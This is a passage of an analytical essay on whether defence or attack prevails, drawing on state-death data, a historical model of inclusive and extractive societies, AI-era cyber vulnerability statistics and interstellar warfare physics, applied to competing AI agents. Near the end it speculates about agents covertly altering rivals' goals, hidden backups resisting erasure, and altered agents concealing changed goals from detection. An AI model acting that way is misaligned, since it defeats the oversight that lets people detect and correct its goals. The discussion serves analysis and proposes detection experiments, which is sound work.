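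Van Evera (1998) suggests asking how likely a determined aggressor would be to conquer a state with similar resources, and counts diplomacy as well as weapons among the factors that affect this likelihood. Fearon had already criticised Van Evera's earlier work for including diplomacy. If alliances count as defence, the claim that defence prevents war is close to the claim that there is less war when states try to avoid it.

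Fearon also thinks it is virtually impossible to add up the effects of every invention in a period. In the nineteenth century armies became far more mobile, but breech-loading rifles increased firepower, and nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. Fearon therefore judges the balance by looking at the wars. Long wars of attrition that move borders only slightly suggest that defence had the advantage, while short wars with decisive battles suggest that attack did. The table compares two periods of European history, using data collected by the political scientist Jack Levy.

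| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars between great powers, per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Wars involving any great power, per year | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Median length of those wars | 4 years | under 10 months |
| Average great-power battle deaths in them | 152,000 | 38,620 |

Defence had the advantage in the first period by this measure, yet great powers fought one another more than three times as often. Improved fortresses had made invasion slow, and Frederick the Great wrote that the most a prince could expect from a run of victories was a small frontier city, or land too poor to repay the expense of taking it. But starting such a war was fairly safe because a ruler who lost rarely lost the throne, whereas after Napoleon defeat could bring down a regime.

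Easy defence therefore did not bring peace. When defence is easy, an agent that spends resources on its values might keep its territory but also have to spend resources on one war after another. Bressler and colleagues instead predict that a large defensive advantage keeps both wars and armies small. The history could still fit their model if defence was only moderately strong before 1789, because the longest and most destructive wars in the model come at intermediate levels of offensive advantage.

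For a long time, the First World War was the main evidence that easy attack causes war. Karen Ruth Adams (2003/04) looked beyond this single case by comparing rates of attack and conquest under different balances. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, modelled the number of wars and militarised disputes over time. Their results cast doubt on whether shifts in the balance have an important effect.

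The frequency of war is only indirectly relevant to whether states survive. Fearon's measure of the balance between attack and defence can't show whether easy defence helps them survive, because it is based partly on how much territory changed hands. Conquest is therefore rare under strong defence almost by definition.

### How often states die

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal says a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Fazal (2022) reports in *The Return of Conquest?* that one state died every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, when there were about a third as many states as today. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. Linda Kinstler (2026), in a Hebrew essay on how states die, gives Fazal's total as 66 deaths among 207 states by 2000.

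If there were about 65 states, one death every three years means each had roughly a 0.5 percent chance of dying each year. At that rate, a state would have about a 40 percent chance of dying within a century and more than a 99 percent chance within a thousand years.

In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. States located between two rivals, however, were significantly more likely to die. Each rival feared that the other would take the state in the middle, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland between them in this way from 1772 to 1795. Most states are weaker than at least one neighbour, so their survival may depend on whether that neighbour has a reason to attack.

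States with diplomatic recognition also tended to survive more often. States in Africa and Asia that had only trade agreements with the colonial powers died more often than Latin American and Middle Eastern states, where those powers kept embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab but never opened missions there, and often invaded later. Britain may have opened no missions because it already intended to invade, so their absence may not have caused the invasions.

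After 1945 violent state death almost stopped. Fazal's *State Death* attributes this largely to a norm against conquest that the United States supported, and warns that violent deaths could become common again if American power or preferences changed. Nuclear weapons, which made war between great powers more dangerous, may also explain the decline. So may trade, which let countries obtain one another's resources without seizing them and so reduced q, the share of a defender's resources that an attacker can gain. Unlike nuclear weapons and trade, a norm protects a weak state only while others are willing to punish violations.

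The norm against conquest may explain less than it seems to. *How States Die* (Lemke, 2025) also counts groups that hold territory without international recognition, such as Somaliland. The chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* reports that deaths in the developing world became less likely after 1945 only for these unrecognised groups, even though the norm is supposed to protect recognised states. Lemke also finds no relationship between a state's strength and its survival. The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch points out that Lemke's definition of death is unusually broad and includes some cases in which a group holding territory replaces the government. The two sets of results are therefore not strictly comparable.

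Large conquests have become rarer since 1945, but small seizures of territory have continued, according to a notice of Dan Altman's *Taking Territory* from Dartmouth's Dickey Center (2026). The New Books Network reports that the book draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024.

The number of surviving states can be a misleading measure of value diversity, because a state can keep its borders while an outside power decides which values its government may pursue. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier government and claimed no land. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978.

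Security also does not determine how people use the resources it frees. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who found that when borders are fixed, leaders of weak states do not have to guard against invasion. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, did not need a strong army to defend the country's borders and concentrated on extracting its wealth for himself.

### A model in which the weaker side lasts

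Counts of state deaths do not separate militarised societies from others, but *Survival of the Weakest* (Levine and Modica, 2022) models that difference directly. Two societies each start with one unit of land, and each has a commercial elite that pays a transfer to a military elite. In an extractive society, the transfer is 1 per unit of land and the military elite decides when to fight. In an inclusive society, the transfer is smaller, t, and the commercial elite decides. After a conquest, the winner's military elite collects the full transfer of 1 from the conquered land, even if the winner is inclusive at home.

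In each period, one group has a chance to attack the other society or, if it is living under occupation, to rebel. It usually declines because war is costly. If it does fight, each side chooses a level of effort between 0 and 1, and

chance of success = b + a × (attacker's effort − [(1 − w) × defender's effort + w])

Here w measures how effective fixed fortifications are, a measures how much effort matters, and b depends on outsiders, which are powers that can interfere but are hard to invade, such as England behind the Channel or the nomads north of China. Strong outsiders help rebels and hinder conquerors.

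No arrangement lasts forever in the model, but when wars are rare, the two societies spend nearly all their time in one arrangement, which Levine and Modica's main theorem identifies.

| Outsiders | Fortifications | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Effective or not | One extractive society rules both |
| Strong | Effective | Two extractive societies |
| Strong | Ineffective | Two inclusive societies |

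The last outcome also requires t to be below about 0.38 and

w < 1 − √(t(1 − t)/(1 − 2t))

Inclusive societies last when w is below about 0.66 if t is 0.1, or below about 0.28 if t is 0.3. A commercial elite that already pays its own military heavily has less to lose from conquest, so it fights less hard to prevent it.

### Why weaker walls could help

Surprisingly, less militarised societies do better when their walls are worse. When w is 1, the defender is equally safe whether it fights hard or not at all. When w is 0, its safety depends entirely on effort. A defender that makes the maximum effort is equally safe in both cases, so cannon, which could break down walls, hurt only defenders that made less than the maximum effort.

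Commercial elites ruling a conquered society are the least motivated defenders in the model. The profits of empire go to their own society's military elite, so the commercial elites lose nothing if the conquered society breaks away. The following figures come from working through the model with a = 0.3, b = 0.5 and t = 0.1, where an effort of x reduces an elite's payoff by x²/2.

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | w = 0 | w = 0.8 |
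|---|---|---|
| Against an inclusive occupier | 58% | 34% |
| Against an extractive occupier | 50% | 35% |

Without effective walls, people under an inclusive occupier have a better chance of freeing themselves because the occupier makes little effort. This hardly matters when walls are strong. If the people free themselves, there are again two inclusive societies. An inclusive society defends its own land almost as well as an extractive one. With w = 0, an extractive invader succeeds 51 percent of the time against an inclusive neighbour and 50 percent against an extractive one. Commercial elites also gain nothing from conquest, so two inclusive neighbours rarely attack each other.

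Levine and Modica first assume that both kinds of society can raise forces equally easily. When they drop this assumption and set t and w to 0, the inclusive outcome survives as long as military effort is less than three times as burdensome for inclusive societies as for the other kind. This extra burden is the closest thing in the model to a disadvantage from holding particular values, and the inclusive outcome can survive a large one. But this result depends on strong outsiders and on occupiers with little reason to keep what they have conquered.

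### Europe, China and India

Levine and Modica compare the theorem with 15 periods, most of them before 1600.

| Conditions | Predicted outcome | Periods |
|---|---|---|
| Weak outsiders | One extractive society | Rome, Han China, China from 1280 to 1839, Mughal India |
| Strong outsiders, strong walls | Several extractive societies | India in four periods before 1526, China from 221 to 588, Europe in three periods from 330 to 1292, Sui and Tang China |
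| Strong outsiders, weak walls | Several inclusive societies | Song China, Europe from 1293 to 1607 |

The prediction fails only for Sui and Tang China, which had a single ruler despite strong outsiders. India had strong outsiders for most of its history, but cannon seem to have arrived only with the Mughals, and by then the outsiders were relatively weak. Song China had both strong outsiders and gunpowder bombs that could destroy walls. Military power declined there, and civilians took over much of local government. The Mongol conquests then drew so many people out of Mongolia that China no longer faced strong outsiders, and extractive rule returned.

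Getting 14 of 15 predictions right is less impressive than it sounds, since Levine and Modica chose their cut-off between weak and strong outsiders partly because it "organizes the data well". They count outsiders as weak if their population is 5.5 percent or less of the region's, and as strong if it is 5.6 percent or more. By one of their two methods for each region, China in the year 1 and India in 1500 fall just below the cut-off at 5.5 percent, and Europe in 500 falls just above it at 5.6. The theory still gets 12 right when they reclassify the most doubtful cases against it. However, the claim about cannon rests on only the two periods that were inclusive.

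The timing in Europe is also a problem for the model. The share of towns with charters of self-government rose from about 10 percent in 1100 to 55 percent in 1200, long before cannon could break down a castle. Large guns breached a French fortress in 1375, and Constantinople fell to cannon in 1453. Levine and Modica answer that cannon allowed inclusive societies to last rather than creating them. But Fearon describes how the fortresses of the seventeenth century more than made up for the gains in artillery, and under the model this should have favoured extractive societies again. Levine and Modica stop applying the model before then, because its assumptions no longer held once Europeans had begun to build overseas empires.

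Song China raises a different problem, because the Mongols conquered it even though they were among the outsiders that should have kept the balance in place. In the model, outsiders affect wars between others but never start their own. Levine and Modica argue that the conquerors soon became insiders, with new outsiders beyond the border. That may reconcile these events with the theory, but the inclusive society did not survive the conquest.

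Across all 15 periods, inclusive societies account for about 6 of 57 centuries, and single rulers for about 20. Rome and Han China both had strong walls and still came under single rulers. Once one power holds everything, fortifications protect it against rebels. A high k thus helps preserve many independent agents only if it is in place before one of them wins.

Computer simulations also suggest that competition does not reliably allow several states to survive. Cederman (1997) modelled the balance of power in *Emergent Actors in World Politics*. According to a review in JASSS, his approach treats states as products of the process instead of taking them as given. In his simulations, fierce competition for power could end with one dominant state, although many theorists of international relations had expected the other states to combine against any that became too strong.

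### What carries over to AI agents

About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later returned, often because their people resisted. A defeated AI agent might leave nobody to resist, because the winner could erase its machines and run its own copies on them. In Levine and Modica's model, if rebellion is impossible, every balance of power eventually ends in permanent conquest. A hidden backup of the defeated agent could resist as a conquered people would, but it would need to regain enough computing power to matter.

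The advantage of weak walls would probably also disappear. Copies of an AI with a single goal would guard captured machines as hard as their own, so rebels would never face an indifferent occupier. A coalition whose members divided the gains of conquest unequally would be closer to the human case.

Distance has also protected states. In the data Fearon used, 59 of the 67 wars between states since 1815 were between neighbours or countries separated by less than 150 miles of water. AI agents on a shared network would lack that protection against software attacks, but a rival would still have to physically reach their chips and power plants to capture them.

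States also had time to develop rules. The League of Nations covenant of 1919 and the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 were meant to restrain conquest, but the norm against conquest took hold only after another world war. If AI agents fought and rebuilt a hundred times faster than states, a state's 0.5 percent yearly chance of death would correspond to about 40 percent for an agent. Agents with values that put them at a competitive disadvantage might not survive long enough for a norm to develop, so they would need enforceable rules before serious competition began.

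Those rules would have to cover small seizures too. An agent that loses 1 percent of its computing power each year, in amounts too small for others to punish, has 37 percent left after a century.

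## What cyber attack and defence show about AI agents

Because an AI agent runs on software, an intruder who gets far enough into its systems can copy, disable or alter it. Copying leaves the agent running but gives a rival its skills and secrets. Disabling it is much like the death of a state, unless a backup survives. If the intruder changes its goals, the agent keeps its machines and abilities but uses them for something else, whereas conquered people still remember what they wanted before the war.

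Theories of territorial conquest don't cover cases where an attacker changes its victim's goals. The nearest historical case is a puppet government like the one the Soviet Union installed in Hungary in 1956, but the Hungarians still had their own wishes. An altered agent will not rebel, because it now has its attacker's goals. Counting the surviving agents would not reveal the change either. If one agent altered nine others to match itself, all ten would still exist, but with only one set of goals.

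Altering an agent's goals also helps the attacker more than destroying the agent does, because it can make the agent switch sides. In the earlier example, a pact of five agents could survive if one member became neutral, but not if that member joined the attackers.

Damaging an agent's goals is probably easier than replacing them with goals the attacker chose. If goals emerge from many interacting parts, as Tomasik suspects, an attacker has to understand the victim's mind in detail to replace them. A rival built from the same underlying model would already have much of that knowledge. The victim can keep a clean copy of itself offline and periodically check itself against it, but learning also makes an agent differ from its old copy, so the victim has to work out which differences come from tampering.

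An agent that controls more is also a more attractive target. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns against AI systems that gather so much information or control that they become worth stealing or manipulating.

### Slayton on skills and goals

According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, scholars lean towards the view that cyberspace favours attackers, but they have reached no consensus. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, calls this view dangerous and misguided. Slayton compares the net benefit of attacking with the net benefit of defending, whereas the cost ratio k covers only the costs.

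Slayton accepts that complexity helps attackers, since the defender of a huge system is unlikely to find every flaw before the attacker finds one. But the defender has full access to its own system, while the attacker can reach only parts of it. A well-run organisation can also check for common errors before it releases software, keep scanning for new ones and install updates promptly. Slayton therefore attributes most failures of cyber defence to poor management, and most successful attacks to the simplicity of the attackers' goals.

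Stuxnet's goal of secretly sabotaging the centrifuges at Iran's nuclear plant was difficult to achieve. The attackers had to know how Iranian engineers set and controlled the pressure inside the centrifuges. Engineers mostly pass on such knowledge in person, so the attackers needed human spies. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. This implies that k was above 1. But both sides valued the outcome at much more than they spent, so a high k might not have deterred the attackers.

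Secretly rewriting an agent's goals looks more like Stuxnet than like stealing a file. If the comparison holds, k is higher for rewriting goals than for theft.

Slayton found that most of the cost of both attack and defence came from skilled labour rather than technology. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites Ablon and Bogart (2017), who found that researchers who look for flaws stay up to date for only about three years, and that turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. AI that can do this work removes the shortage of skilled people that used to limit the number of attacks. It also relieves the defenders' shortage, but they still have to test and install each repair.

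Slayton adds that attack and defence need very similar skills, and that spying on a rival's network to protect oneself looks the same as spying to prepare an attack. This is Jervis's problem of telling offensive from defensive measures. A state that keeps software flaws secret for later attacks also leaves them unfixed in its own power grids and hospitals.

### What it takes to find and repair a flaw

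Researchers can measure how much it costs to find a software flaw, how soon attackers exploit it, how soon defenders repair it and how much victims lose. The most careful measurements of finding and repairing flaws come from a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered AI systems that worked without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of code from real open-source projects.

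DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected results. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair.

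DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. According to the slides of DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, this is the cost of each success in demonstrating a flaw, repairing it or assessing a report about it. Several teams could succeed with the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found. That is still modest, since companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw.

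The contest had no attackers, but its results allow a rough guess at how one would have done. Suppose an attacker as capable as all seven teams together had searched the planted flaws independently. It would also have found about 54. If the defenders had repaired everything they found, about 8 of the attacker's flaws would still have worked. Since they repaired only 43, the number is about 17. More than half of the attacker's openings therefore come from the gap between finding flaws and repairing them. (If the attacker had found exactly the same 54 flaws as the defenders, all 11 of its openings would come from that gap.)

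AI has become much better at finding flaws since then. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. In a paid follow-up that ended in March 2026, the DARPA contest's finalists found 83 flaws in software that people actually use, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

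### Flaws found and repaired in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search important software for flaws. By late May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious ones. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), progress used to be limited by how quickly flaws could be found, and is now limited by how quickly they can be verified, disclosed and repaired. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from partners between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software by October.

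Repairs are harder to count. Three reports on open-source software give very different impressions: The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a security company that tracks which flaws attackers use.

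| Date in 2026 | Flaws counted | Repaired | Share repaired | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 1,726 validated | 97 | 6% | The Next Web |
| 2 November | 37,966 candidates | 217 | 0.6% | VulnCheck |
| 30 November | 5,087 identified | 629 | 12% | EconoTimes |

The figure for early November is low partly because it counts candidates that nobody had confirmed. Anthropic had also made only 7,349 of them public, and maintainers cannot repair flaws they have not heard about. The two November counts of repairs conflict, perhaps because Anthropic updates its public list only occasionally. Even with the highest share of repairs, about seven in eight flaws remain open.

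In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that it was strange that almost nothing had been patched, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, defends the project on one point, noting that the public list omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part.

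Checking is one cause of the delay. By October Anthropic's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Anthropic then began offering scans directly to open-source projects, which moves some of the checking to their maintainers. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They rated six as low in severity and rejected the other 19, or 76 percent of those assessed, as not being security flaws, although Anthropic claims that 94 percent of its findings are genuine. One project is a small sample, but each false alarm takes time that maintainers could have spent on repairs.

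Organisations with paid staff and control over their own software seem to be much better at repairing flaws. Mozilla repaired 271 AI-found flaws in one Firefox release, according to Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This fits Slayton's claim that organisation matters as much as technology. An AI agent that maintains all its own software might repair it as quickly as these companies do, while one that depends on volunteers' code would have to wait for them or write its own repairs.

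Attackers use only a small share of the flaws they could use. The security researcher Josh Bressers counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and found that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or 1.4 percent. VulnCheck attributes 442 disclosed flaws to Anthropic, of which attackers had exploited two, compared with the six expected at the average rate. Most criminals do not need a new flaw when an old one still works somewhere, so a long list of open flaws can make ordinary victims look less safe than they are. The low rate is less reassuring for an agent with a determined rival, because the rival may need only one flaw.

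Defenders also have less and less time to react. In a thread that Menon reposted, the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth put the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, which suggests that exploitation typically starts a week before defenders could have reacted. Perlroth gave no source for the figure. The average can include only flaws that someone exploits, so it leaves out the other 98 or 99 percent.

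Other people may find the same flaw before it is repaired. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that AI has made this more likely. Anthropic has therefore shortened its deadline for publishing a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance each day of finding a given unrepaired flaw. The chance of finding it is 60 percent over 90 days and 26 percent over 30. If the daily chance is 5 percent, the chance is 79 percent even over 30 days. The shorter deadline helps only if maintainers can repair flaws in time, because publication shows attackers where to look.

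### Repairs that cause outages

Within about a week in November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose network fault stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. The US government found no sign that the failures were connected or that criminals had caused them. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that organisations are racing to repair flaws that AI tools uncover, and that this race can lead to glitches. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun to install over the summer.

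Yuval Itzchakov, who works for a company that sells automated security testing, told Reuters that organisations now install emergency repairs in core systems within hours, often without full testing. Such repairs change components that everything else depends on. Suppose each repair independently has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage. An organisation that installs 60 repairs in a month would then have a 6 percent chance of at least one outage, and one that installs 1,200 would have a 70 percent chance. Nobody has shown that hurried repairs caused most of the November failures, and some of those failures may have been unrelated to security.

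Outages of this kind lower k, because the defender gives up working time as well as money for each unit of protection. Lohn had warned in 2025 that an unreliable repair could do the damage it was meant to prevent, and concluded that defenders need reliability from AI more than originality. Attackers, by contrast, can usually tolerate mistakes but depend on finding something new.

### Whether defenders gain in the long run

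Lohn collected arguments on both sides without ruling on them, and found no single answer. For example, AI might make all cyber activity much cheaper, which could help defenders, who spend more today, or attackers, who could make more attempts. (If prices fell equally for both sides, k would stay the same, since each could buy proportionally more.) Lohn still expects AI to make systems safer overall, provided it doesn't find new flaws and kinds of attack faster than defenders with AI can deal with them.

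Defenders have several advantages that attackers lack. They can run powerful AI on large servers, while an intruder inside their network may have to use a small model, or send little data out, to avoid setting off an alarm. Defenders can use AI to rewrite old code that no one has had time to clean up. A power plant that runs on a built-in AI may no longer need an internet connection. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, also thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers.

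Early access gives defenders a head start, but its value depends on how fast they repair the flaws they find. Suppose defenders can use a model six months before attackers have one as good, and every open flaw is equally likely to be repaired on any given day. If repairs take a month on average, defenders will have closed more than 99 percent of the flaws by the time attackers catch up. If repairs take a year on average, they will have closed 39 percent, and attackers will find most of the rest still open. Mozilla may be close to the first case, while much of the open-source software in the Glasswing scans looks closer to the second.

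AI could shorten the delay by writing the repairs, as it did in the DARPA contest, but its repairs can contain new flaws. *The Hacker News* quotes a finding that roughly 44 percent of AI coding tasks introduced a risk. If 44 in every 100 repairs each created one new flaw, a defender would need about 179 repairs to remove 100 original flaws and all the new ones created along the way. The process still ends as long as each repair creates less than one new flaw on average and the defender can find the new flaws. Installing repairs is often slower than writing them, and Lohn recommends paying for technology that can update systems while they run.

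Formally verified software would help defenders most. Programmers write a specification of what a program must do and prove mathematically that the code meets it. Within the limits of the specification, no amount of searching will turn up a flaw, so k for that route of attack is effectively infinite. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system core of roughly 10,000 lines, whereas the DARPA contest covered 54 million lines. Lohn notes that only a few small pieces of software and hardware are provably secure so far, and that even encryption is only believed to be hard to break. AI that writes proofs could change this quickly. Attackers would then concentrate on whatever nobody had verified, such as hardware, employees or the specification itself. They could also target an AI agent's goals, because although a proof can establish that a program never writes to a certain file, nobody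 has a specification of what it means for a neural network to keep its values.

The argument that AI will favour attackers rests on the many systems that will stay unrepaired. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that advances in computing are making old equipment age much faster. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington research institute CNAS, accepts that AI has so far helped defenders by letting them do more and respond in real time, but expects newer systems to favour attackers, partly because the most capable models are becoming more expensive to run. This expense is probably a bigger problem for defenders, because a defender has to search everything it owns, while an attacker can spend the same amount on one target.

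These two cases may apply to different victims. An essay in *Lawfare* argues that automation makes the least difference when states attack large, wealthy organisations, which have more data to train their defences on, and the most difference where the stakes are lower. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* raises a similar concern about organisations that lag behind. If the same holds among AI agents, k is higher for rich agents than for poor ones. An agent whose values have slowed its growth would then face stronger rivals and also get less protection from each unit it spends on defence. The *Lawfare* essay also warns that as attacks on strong targets become harder, attackers may take bigger risks and stake everything on a single dramatic strike.

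### Building defence first

In the essay "My techno-optimism" (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that people should change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up those that favour defence. He named this approach "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. His examples include protection against pandemics and secure software. Buterin believes that easy defence prevents losses and also gives open and free societies a better chance to last, as in places that are hard to invade, such as Switzerland.

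In the terms used here, the proposal is to raise k before competition between AI agents becomes serious, and so before any agent has won. The proposal also fits the evidence that flaws are being found faster than they are repaired, since money spent on repair would help defenders more than a better tool for finding flaws would.

Slayton's point about shared skills is an obstacle to the proposal, because a tool that finds flaws for a defender also finds them for an attacker. The proposal works best for technology that is of little use to attackers, such as verified software, updates without downtime and limits on how fast a program may delete files. Developers can restrict who uses tools that serve both sides. Anthropic, for example, lets vetted security professionals use its models with fewer safeguards. *The Hacker News* describes a test of 50 cyber tasks in which Claude Opus 5.5 blocked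 every task for ordinary users and 46 for users approved for defensive work. For users approved to test systems by attacking them, it blocked none and completed 34.

Restricted access lasts only until someone else builds or releases an equally good model. It also lets the developer decide who gets the best protection. If the developer refuses access to agents whose goals it dislikes, k will be high for some values and low for others, and restricting access may reduce the diversity that easy defence is supposed to protect.

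### How far cyber data can estimate k

Calculating k requires knowing how much attackers spend and how much defenders spend to stop them. Defenders' spending is partly known. Lohn puts it at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, with losses estimated in the trillions. But losses don't measure what attackers spend, and attackers don't disclose their spending or report their failed attempts.

Repeated attacks put an upper limit on k, because an attacker who wants a profit stops when kd exceeds q. Suppose a company spends 5 percent of its resources on defence (d), and criminals keep making a profit by capturing 4 percent (q). Then k must be below 0.8 for those attacks. Calculating this limit requires knowing what the criminals gain, which may be less than the company loses. If the company loses 20 percent because its factories stand idle, using that loss as q would wrongly put the limit at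 4.

The data also don't show whether more searching for flaws now helps attackers or defenders. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, it helps attackers until each side finds about half of all flaws, and defenders after that. The DARPA systems found 86 percent of the planted flaws, well past that point. In Anthropic's list, duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, and VulnCheck takes them as a sign that others had found the same flaws first. They make up 4 percent of all candidates, or 23 percent of those Anthropic had made public. If others have found roughly these shares of the flaws in real software, more searching there still helps attackers. Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones, which would explain part of the difference between the two cases. Some duplicates may also be repeats within Anthropic's own list.

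Changes in k over time are easier to estimate than k itself. If the time to exploit a flaw falls faster than the time to repair it, k is falling for the systems concerned. Averages can mislead here too, because writing a repair now takes only minutes in contests, while installing one may still take months.

None of these figures covers changes to an agent's values. Companies count stolen records, ransoms and lost workdays, and today's software has no goals to lose in this sense. Experimenters could give test agents known goals, have one team secretly try to change those goals and another try to detect the changes, and record what each side spends. They would also have to let the altered agents try to hide the changes, since an agent with new goals has a reason to protect them.

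## Attack and defence between star systems

Distance gives AI agents little protection on a shared network, but even a radio signal takes years to travel between neighbouring stars. Nearly all the matter and energy that agents could ever use lies outside the solar system, so the balance between attack and defence there may decide which values last. If distance protects whoever holds a star or a galaxy, agents with very different goals could each keep a share for billions of years. If it doesn't, a rival that cares only about growth might eventually take everything.

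Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours argued in 2026 that the balance of attack and defence between star systems probably determines whether the universe becomes a patchwork of peaceful civilizations or falls into endless war. The balance also affects how many of the restraints on locust-like agents discussed in Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* are needed. Nobody has fought over a star system, so the arguments mix established physics with models and guesses.

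### Hanson's model of the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled settlers who spread between "oases" such as stars. A seed ship lands and starts a colony, which grows for a time s and then launches seeds of its own. Many of these die on the way, for instance by hitting dust. If the colony has R(s) units of resources to spend on launches, each seed takes C units, and A(x) seeds must leave for one to survive a trip of length x, then

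surviving seeds per colony = R(s) ÷ (C × A(x))

With ships that fly at speed v, and leaving out the time they take to stop, the settlers advance at an average speed of

x ÷ (s + x/v)

If colonies at the front regularly produced more than one surviving seed each, some could launch a little sooner or aim a little further and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This would continue until nobody could go faster without dying out, and by then each colony would leave only one surviving seed on average. If the death rate in flight is constant, even the fastest settlers wait until their colony's growth starts to slow before launching.

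A made-up example shows how this affects values that take up resources. Suppose usable stars are 10 light-years apart and ships fly at half the speed of light. One group's colonies must grow for 30 years before they launch new ships, so each hop takes 50 years. A second group spends a fifth of its resources on its values, so its colonies need 37.5 years to grow and each hop takes 57.5 years. When the first group has gone 1,000 light-years, the second is 130 light-years behind and finds the good sites taken.

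Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, which stand for resources that support only slow growth. Settlers who fall behind the front but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry after it instead of building lasting civilizations. A later, slower wave of settlers with quite different preferences might live on the remaining resources, so diversity could survive behind the front.

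The model assumes that settlers' values vary, that colonies act independently, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to work. It also gives each site to whoever lands first and ignores differences in how hard sites are to defend, so it does not include k. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, adds that the mix of "personalities" among settlers depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

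The strength of selection also depends on the length of each hop. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's many short hops with settlement over long distances, which takes few generations and so gives selection fewer chances to act. In the example above, the second group reaches the 1,000 light-year mark 750 years late after a hundred short hops, but only 7.5 years late after a single long one.

### What distance does to an attack

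The case for defence starts with energy, because deflecting a projectile takes far less of it than launching one. A one-kilogram projectile moving at 90 percent of the speed of light carries about 1.2 × 10^17 joules, as much as 28 megatons of TNT, and the attacker has to supply all of it. To make the projectile miss by 1,000 kilometres from one light-hour away, the defender must give it a sideways speed of 250 metres per second. Even with only the pressure of laser light, a very inefficient way to push something, that takes about 1.7 × 10^11 joules. The attacker needs roughly 700,000 times as much.

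That would be an enormous k if the defender never missed. But if only one part in 10,000 of the light hits the projectile, k falls to about 70, and a projectile that can steer back on course lowers it further. Deflecting a heavy projectile takes a vast amount of energy, as *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, objects, but launching one takes far more. Finding the projectiles is probably harder than deflecting them. At that speed a one-gram pellet carries the energy of 28 kilotons of TNT, so an attacker can send swarms of tiny but deadly projectiles.

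An attacker that wants to capture something must also slow down. Suppose its ships approach at 90 percent of the speed of light and brake with rockets whose exhaust leaves at 10 percent of the speed of light. For every tonne that comes to a stop, they must start braking with about 2.5 million tonnes of ship and fuel, or 243 tonnes if they approach at half the speed of light. A magnetic sail could brake against the thin gas between galaxies without fuel, as the critique points out, but it would glow as it slowed. The invaders would then face a defender with all its industry nearby, while their own supplies were millions of years away.

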